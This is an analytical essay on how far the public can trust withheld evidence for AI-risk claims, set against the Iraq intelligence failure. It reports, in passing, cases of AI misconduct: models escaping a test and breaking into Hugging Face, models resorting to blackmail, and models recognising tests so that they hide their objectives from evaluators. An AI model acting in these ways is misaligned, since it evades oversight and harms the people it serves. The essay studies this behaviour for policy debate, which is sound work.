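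On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued at a hearing for compulsory testing of advanced models before release. He said General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, had told him that Mythos took only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". US officials later clarified that the model had found flaws quickly but had not exploited them, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. The test was a controlled exercise.

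Social media users soon repeated the remark without its context, as Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* recounts. TechSpot reported that the remark had become the most cited explanation for the order of 12 June, but the press had inferred that link. Like the British claim about 45 minutes, the remark became more alarming as it lost its details. In this case, outsiders could not recover the details, because the results of a test on classified systems are presumably classified too.

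### Reasons to suspect a false alarm

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk to national security and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and the government had to give the court the record meant to justify its decision. A judge described that record as "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

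That designation was a different decision by a different department, so the judge's remark does not show that the evidence in June was slim too. But there was good reason to think this administration more likely to raise a false alarm about Anthropic than about a company it had no quarrel with. However, the complaint came from a company that had invested in Anthropic, and the administration lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be odd if it had only wanted a pretext to punish Anthropic.

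The lawsuit over the designation also put the government's record before an independent reader within months. According to The Next Web (2026), the American legal technology company Legion LegalTech sued over the June order on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later.

### What members of Congress asked

Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, while the models were still unavailable. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they asked for the factual basis of the alleged military intelligence risk, the technical evaluations behind it and the names of the bodies that had prepared them. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and whether officials had shown Anthropic the evidence and given it time to respond. They requested a reply by 26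 June and offered to hold a classified discussion "if necessary", which suggests they did not know whether the evidence was classified either.

On 3 August Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration about what they called an "undisclosed national security concern later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". (A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards.) They gave officials 30 days to send an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). As vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, Warner has better access to secrets than almost any other senator. He may have seen the evidence himself, since "undisclosed" may mean only that the public hadn't.

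The senators asked nine questions about standards, legal authority, the officials responsible, appeals and the effect on competition with China. They did not ask for the evidence behind the June order. Answers would have helped a company predict the next order and might have made that order better supported. But unlike answers to the House members' questions, they would not have shown whether the June order was justified.

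An unclassified answer with a secret annex is a sensible format if officials use the annex only for details that need protection. They should not use it to withhold dissents, which the CIA left out of its 2002 white paper.

The senators also raised the case of OpenAI, which had limited access to its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June after discussions with the administration. An informal request like this is harder to examine than an order, because it may leave no letter for reporters to obtain or a court to review. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

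### A framework without a text

President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set a deadline for that process, under which developers would give the government early access to powerful models. On 3 August, the date of the senators' letter, the administration announced that it had finished the framework on time. It did not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026). Citing Politico, Gioino adds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had read a draft in late July and suggested changes.

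Some of the framework may need to stay secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a hostile government could learn which weaknesses worried American officials. But without revealing anything about the tests, officials could explain who makes a decision, how a company can challenge it and whether outside experts take part, which is what the senators had asked for. Officials had also shown a draft to three companies they would be testing, giving those companies a chance to influence rules that voters had not seen.

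### Briefings behind closed doors

Members of Congress and their staff have also heard claims about AI at meetings closed to the public, only some of which were classified:

| Date | Speakers | Audience | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2023 | Pentagon, intelligence and White House officials | About 70 senators | Classified |
| April 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | House Homeland Security Committee staff | Classified, according to a committee aide |
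| 13 May 2026 | Anthropic | House Homeland Security Committee | Private |
| 16 September 2026 (planned) | Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra | Senators of both parties | Private |

The 2023 session most resembled the briefings on Iraq because government officials presented secret material to legislators. The speakers included Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence. Afterwards the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, called it a "candid, wake up call", according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says*. Voters could learn from this that the briefing had impressed Schumer, but not which danger he had in mind or how good the evidence was.

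When OpenAI and Anthropic met with a House committee in April 2026, the companies were the main speakers. They discussed their new models, the danger to infrastructure such as power and water, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. A meeting about a company's own tests may have to be classified if government secrets are likely to come up. Staff who attend may then be wary of repeating anything they heard, including results the company could have published.

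The May briefing was apparently not classified, since Democrats on the committee were still asking for a classified one. Anthropic gave a live demonstration of Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*. Watching a model find a flaw is better evidence than hearing that it can, though Anthropic presumably chose the task. The committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee were unable to attend. Many senators also missed the evidence in 2002, when they chose not to read the Iraq estimate available to them.

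Committee members could more easily have tested the claims made at another April briefing. Presenters showed them how models with their safeguards disabled could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called the demonstration "very scary", and his colleague Andy Ogles said most of it was "readily off the shelf". If Ogles was right, independent researchers could obtain similar models and check how much help they gave, without access to secret information.

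Senator Bernie Sanders arranged the September meeting. Hinton is a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Cotra had investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No AI developer was listed as a speaker, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026).

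Keeping such a meeting private hinders checking much less than classifying it would. Hinton and Tegmark have argued publicly for years that AI is dangerous, and a senator who doubted something they said could repeat it to another expert the next day, which Bob Graham could not do with the Iraq estimate. Voters still lose something, because they cannot hear which questions the speakers failed to answer.

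### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI, to coordinate federal policy. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the government's responsibility for them, according to Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, which cites a Wall Street Journal story. Counting from the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027, though the work may be extended.

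The force will also review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The review could give officials more evidence of their own, so they depend less on a call from one company about another. The outside participants include Condoleezza Rice, who was President Bush's national security adviser when he made his case against Iraq.

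Clayton can draw on secret intelligence about foreign AI programmes, which a panel of outside scientists could not. But he now also has a policy to promote. Trump has told the force to keep America ahead in AI, and Clayton has already said that "the risk of not being first is high". He also heads the agencies whose analysts must assess that risk without regard to policy. If they concluded that a foreign rival was further behind than he had suggested, or that racing ahead was the greater danger, they would contradict their director. His predecessor dismissed two senior analysts shortly after the public learned that their council had contradicted the President.

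## Where does the comparison with AI safety organizations hold, and where does it fail?

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, a government cited national security and published no evidence, much as governments did over Iraq. Most AI risk claims come from private organizations, which have different powers and motives. They also differ from one another:

| Organization | How it resembles an intelligence agency | How it differs |
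|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety team | It gathers secret evidence and interprets it | Its employer sells the system it assesses |
| Outside evaluator | It interprets evidence that someone else controls | It can run its own tests, if the developer agrees |
| Research non-profit | It draws long chains of inference from limited evidence | It publishes most of its argument |
| Advocacy group | Hardly at all; it is closer to the politicians who quoted the 2002 estimate | It seldom has secret evidence of its own |

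An AI developer combines jobs that different people did in 2002. The CIA gathered and analysed intelligence, and the President used it to argue for war. Anthropic builds its models, tests them, decides which results to publish and asks Congress for new laws. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are more like the American analysts who had to judge Curveball's reports without meeting him. The evaluators can at least question the model, but the developer decides how long they have and how much they see.

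### Where the comparison holds

Many of the people who warn about AI have known one another for years. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published on Astral Codex Ten, cites a 62-page debate about strategy from October 2013 whose participants included Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. Amodei later worked on safety at OpenAI with Paul Christiano. Christiano left to start a research non-profit, and Amodei left with about a dozen colleagues to start Anthropic, which he now runs. When a developer and a non-profit give the same warning, they may therefore be relying on the same assumptions. Governments that had all relied on Curveball similarly seemed to confirm one another.

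Some of these organizations also share funders. In a hostile opinion piece, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) points out that Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic, helps fund a centre that places journalists in major newsrooms to cover AI. This is a reason not to count every alarming article as independent support, though it doesn't show that anyone writes what the funders want. People in this circle are also far from unanimous. Yudkowsky, for example, thinks nobody should build the systems Amodei is trying to build.

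The worst outcomes predicted for AI are as frightening as the mushroom cloud that President Bush invoked in 2002. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticises journalists for hardly asking where such beliefs came from and for assuming that the people who make a technology must understand it best. That assumption isn't safe, because the Army's rocket specialists were wrong about Iraq's rockets.

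Caveats get lost too. On Friday 27 November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a theoretical breakthrough in code-breaking was coming and that it would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the website of a new group that reviews such discoveries. People began to speculate that AI had broken the encryption that protects banks, even though Aaronson's reassurance had been public for two days. Some experts blamed the lack of information for panic online and in boardrooms, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

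In AI, lost caveats can also make a danger look smaller. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outside researchers reading Anthropic's long safety document found that Mythos 5 was worse than before at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic had disclosed this, but beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Intelligence agencies in 2002 had little reason to play down Iraq's weapons, whereas an AI developer has reasons both to advertise a model's power and to reassure its customers.

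### Do the warnings serve the industry?

Critics say that AI companies profit from frightening people. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Investors need to believe that they are buying an extraordinarily powerful technology, and few technologies sound more powerful than one that could end civilization. A month after that article appeared, in November 2026, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest public share sale in history, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). Senator Bernie Moreno made a similar complaint about Amodei's "alarmist approach" before the sale, according to *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026).

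Others suspect that the companies want rules their competitors can't afford. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argues that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs that large companies can easily absorb but that would ruin makers of small custom models, according to an Axios report reposted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has an interest too, but his point about fixed costs doesn't depend on his motives.

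A third complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that armies already use AI systems to kill people. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He thinks AI companies answer it by changing the subject to the future. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023 and pushed a few months later to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The order of events doesn't show that the warning led to the push. The final Act also put special duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose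 models, the same companies he accuses.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) is mainly about military AI, but one of its objections applies to every kind of AI safety organization. AI developers and safety groups set their own danger thresholds, often in unquantified terms such as "large-scale catastrophe". This criticism would be fair even if every warning were sincere and correct. The paper cites Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure a risk and the public's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people already accept in ordinary life.

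Alexander's essay is a reply to the charge of self-interest. He shows that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. People with no commercial interest in AI are worried too. According to Astral Codex Ten, over half the researchers in a 2024 survey, most of them academics, saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by resigning.

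Alexander concludes that the cynical stories are "clearly false", and he does refute the claim that executives invented the danger to raise their share price. But people can benefit today from a belief they have held for ten years, and they can be sincere and still be wrong, as the analysts were about Iraq.

The warnings have also hurt the companies in some ways. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export*, argues that Anthropic invited government scrutiny by loudly describing what Mythos could do, and lost money by putting strict limits on Fable 5. The government then blocked both models. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers have also been losing patience with AI executives. Yet by the end of November the companies' autumn warnings had led to a voluntary accord and no new law. Harm that a company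 didn't foresee is also poor evidence of its motives, since advertising can backfire.

A listener can judge a developer's claims about risk by asking whether it would say the same thing if the danger were not real. A developer with an ordinary product would still gain from saying that its next model will be frighteningly powerful, or that its current model is safe, so either claim should persuade her very little. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathizes with the cynics partly because Anthropic described Mythos Preview as too dangerous to release and then sold a guarded version two months later. A statement that immediately reduces sales, such as an admission that a product on the market has a serious fault, is more credible. The profit motive therefore generally makes developers' withheld evidence less credible. It applies much less to non-profits, which have no product to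 sell, although alarm may help them raise donations.

### Can outsiders repeat the test?

Claims about a released AI model are easier to check than claims about Iraq's weapons were. UN inspectors had to look for weapons that could have been anywhere in the country, whereas a tester can ask a released model many times to write an attack on a piece of software, and other testers can repeat the experiment. A developer that makes a claim about such a model must expect others to check it, which makes the developer's unpublished results more credible.

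This check hardly works for unreleased models. In November 2026 many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, according to the Axios report in Ya Libnan. Only people to whom the companies give access can test whether those employees are right.

Sometimes an unreleased model produces a result that outsiders can check without it. The code-breaking scare ended on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers on encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. It said that Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind two American standards, one that works faster than known methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. The review group, a panel of 21 researchers, agreed that it was no practical threat. Breaking today's encryption this way would take a number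 of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. Three independent researchers who had read the work told NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) the same thing. (Anthropic is a financial supporter of NPR.)

Cryptographers could examine the mathematics without trusting Anthropic or using Claude, although a published proof doesn't show how much of it an AI system found. One engineer warned that such findings are hard to verify because the quantum computers they concern don't exist yet, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Still, the papers came out only days after the first rumours, whereas UN inspectors waited months for the Niger letters.

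Competition provides another check. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as saying that American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If one of them exaggerates what its best model can do, rivals and the makers of downloadable models will soon have similar models to compare it with. This makes a withheld result more credible, because an exaggeration would not go undetected for long.

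However, rivals share an interest in making AI look powerful. Soon after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it would also keep its GPT-5.4-Cyber model from the general public, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*. OpenAI may have found the same danger independently, or it may have noticed how much attention Anthropic was getting. A test by someone who would gain from contradicting the developer is better evidence than a similar announcement by a competitor. Waiting a few months for a rival to confirm that an ability is dangerous may also be too long, because more people will have the ability by then.

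### Public arguments and open dissent

Much of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't depend on secret tests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a version of it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, before today's models existed, and anyone can read it and look for flaws. The comparison with Iraq is weakest here, because citizens in 2002 were asked to believe that particular weapons were at particular sites, which they couldn't check by reasoning. A public argument reduces how much of the case depends on withheld evidence, though it doesn't make that evidence more credible.

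Theory can still affect how people interpret what they see in private. Analysts who assumed that Saddam was hiding weapons mistook ordinary trucks for chemical convoys. A researcher who expects AI systems to deceive people may similarly mistake a strange answer for scheming when a badly written question had confused the model. If she withholds the full exchange, others can't check it for a more ordinary explanation and have to rely on her interpretation.

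AI experts also disagree in public, unlike the government's centrifuge specialists in 2002. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, says he isn't worried about extinction. He also runs an AI company worth $3 billion. The linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists confine critics like her to a "sceptics box", but readers can find her objections in minutes.

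Open dissent makes a claim with withheld evidence more credible only if the dissenters could see the evidence and found nothing wrong with it. Most public critics have not seen that evidence. One exception, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert*, is an industry figure with access to Mythos Preview who said Anthropic's claims about the model did not stack up. One critic doesn't outweigh the outside tests of Mythos, but in 2002 nobody with comparable access criticized the Iraq estimate so directly in public.

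Other insiders may be less free to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. A colleague who signed would have had to keep any criticism to himself. So outsiders can't assume that a company's former employees agree with it just because they raise no objection.

### Fewer duties of secrecy, and fewer overseers

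An official who publishes classified intelligence may go to prison, but the law seldom requires an AI developer to keep its own test results secret. Contracts may prevent the developer from publishing some results, and it may have good reasons to keep instructions for making a weapon private, but it could publish much of what it withholds. An unexplained refusal to show evidence should therefore count more against a company, a non-profit or an advocacy group than against an official.

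Evidence withheld by private organizations is also less credible because fewer outsiders have a right to inspect it. The intelligence committees in Congress may struggle to get documents, but they eventually criticized the Iraq estimate in detail. No committee has a comparable right to inspect an AI company's files routinely. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to have a third party assess their safety, but the governor vetoed it, and legislators left that requirement out of SB 53 (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*).

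AI companies can still be held to account. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, observes in *Slippery slop* that laws on negligence, defective products and deceptive business practices already apply to them. Securities law can help too. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that outsiders never saw the original date and will not see the training begin. But its author found that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed in October. He believes the company did move something, because false statements in a prospectus carry more legal risk than those in a chief executive's essay.

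Advocacy groups and research non-profits answer mainly to their donors, who may know no more than the public. Outside evaluators depend on developers for access, so they may worry that they won't be invited back if they publish an unwelcome result. If they publish it anyway, that is a reason to take the result more seriously.

### From testing rules to a halt

People in this debate are asking for regulation, not for anything quite like the invasion of Iraq. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent tests and evaluators who work inside the companies with "employee-like access". He would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common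 Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Weaker evidence is enough to justify a waiting period that Congress could repeal, though a modest request doesn't make the evidence more credible. A permanent ban could do far more harm, because it would also prevent any medical and scientific advances the banned systems might have produced.

The most drastic AI safety proposals would raise the Iraq problem again. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments enforcing a worldwide halt should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A government would first need to know where the data centre was and what its owners were using it for. It would probably learn this from secret intelligence, and it would have to ask its public to accept another attack on a hidden facility.

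Forecasts of catastrophe are also harder to settle than claims about weapons. The Iraq Survey Group could search the country and report that the stockpiles weren't there. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it, and survival may be only weak evidence against it. Suppose a listener in 2026 gives equal credence to Hubinger's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years and a sceptic's estimate of 0.1 per cent. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, she should still give Hubinger's estimate 47 per cent of her credence, because he too thought survival was much more likely than extinction.

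People who make such forecasts therefore run little risk of being proved wrong, which makes any evidence they withhold less credible. They can reduce the problem by predicting smaller things that should happen first, such as what a model will be able to do by next summer. If those predictions keep failing, there is less reason to believe their long-term forecasts.

### Models that recognize tests

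The argument that outsiders can retest an AI system assumes that it behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, but some models don't. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail when their goals conflicted with those of their users, and in which models could distinguish a test from real use. They argue that behavioural tests can't establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides its objective when it recognizes a test will get the same test results as a model that has no hidden objective.

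They call a safety claim "fragile" if independent testers can't reproduce the evidence under similar conditions, or if it is the wrong kind of evidence for the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They think behavioural tests alone can show that a model *has* an ability, and can often measure something specific such as bias, but can't show that deception is absent.

The objection that a model may recognize a test does little to weaken a developer's evidence that the model is capable of something dangerous. Someone who watches a model break into a computer knows that it can, whether or not it recognized the test. Evidence that a model is safe is much weaker if the model may have recognized the test, even when reviewers have examined that evidence in confidence, and repeating the test doesn't help if the model recognizes it every time.

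Examining a model's internal workings may eventually provide a better answer, but Seth and Sankarapu think the methods aren't yet mature enough to be sufficient on their own. Outside evaluators seldom have the access to try them. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the model could not deceive well enough to invalidate the company's evidence. That judgment may well be right, but outsiders can only partly check it.

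It would be a mistake to treat a model's good behaviour as a sign of cunning, as CIA analysts did with Iraq when searches for its mobile laboratories found nothing. If a deceptive model would pass every test, passing isn't evidence that a model is honest, but it can't be evidence of deception either.

### One developer's claim and one non-profit's

Anthropic says that AI can't yet build its own successor but "may be capable of it in the near future", and gives this as a reason for the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The best evidence would be what its unreleased models can already do, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic also gains if investors believe the claim. A listener should ask which research tasks the models can now do without help, who measured this, and whether anyone outside Anthropic has repeated the measurements. She should also ask for a date, because a prediction about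 "the near future" can't be proved wrong without one.

She can reasonably support a waiting period on partial evidence if it comes with the evaluators Amodei proposes placing inside the companies, and if they are free to publish their doubts. The period is temporary and would bind Anthropic along with its rivals, and the evaluators could check the claim. If Anthropic later used the same private evidence to ask for a law that stopped its competitors but not itself, she should demand far more evidence.

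MIRI's leaders publicly make a much bolder claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Roughly, they argue that companies are on course to build AI much more capable than people, that it will pursue goals nobody intended, that it will be able to overpower humanity, and that nobody will solve the problem in time. A reader can work through the argument, read its critics and decide how likely each step is. If she thought each of the four steps was 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, she would put the chance of disaster at about 41 per cent, which is alarming but well short of the certainty the title implies. Defenders would answer that disaster could come by several routes, so one weak step in the argument wouldn't rule it out, and she can judge that reply for herself too.

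She should examine MIRI's reasoning more strictly than Anthropic's, because people would lose much more from a worldwide halt than from a three-month delay, and a halt would be harder to undo. But MIRI's honesty hardly matters, since a good argument is just as good when an untrustworthy person makes it. Its honesty would matter if MIRI cited its unpublished research in support of a halt. She should then give that research very little weight until someone outside MIRI had read it and was free to criticize it.
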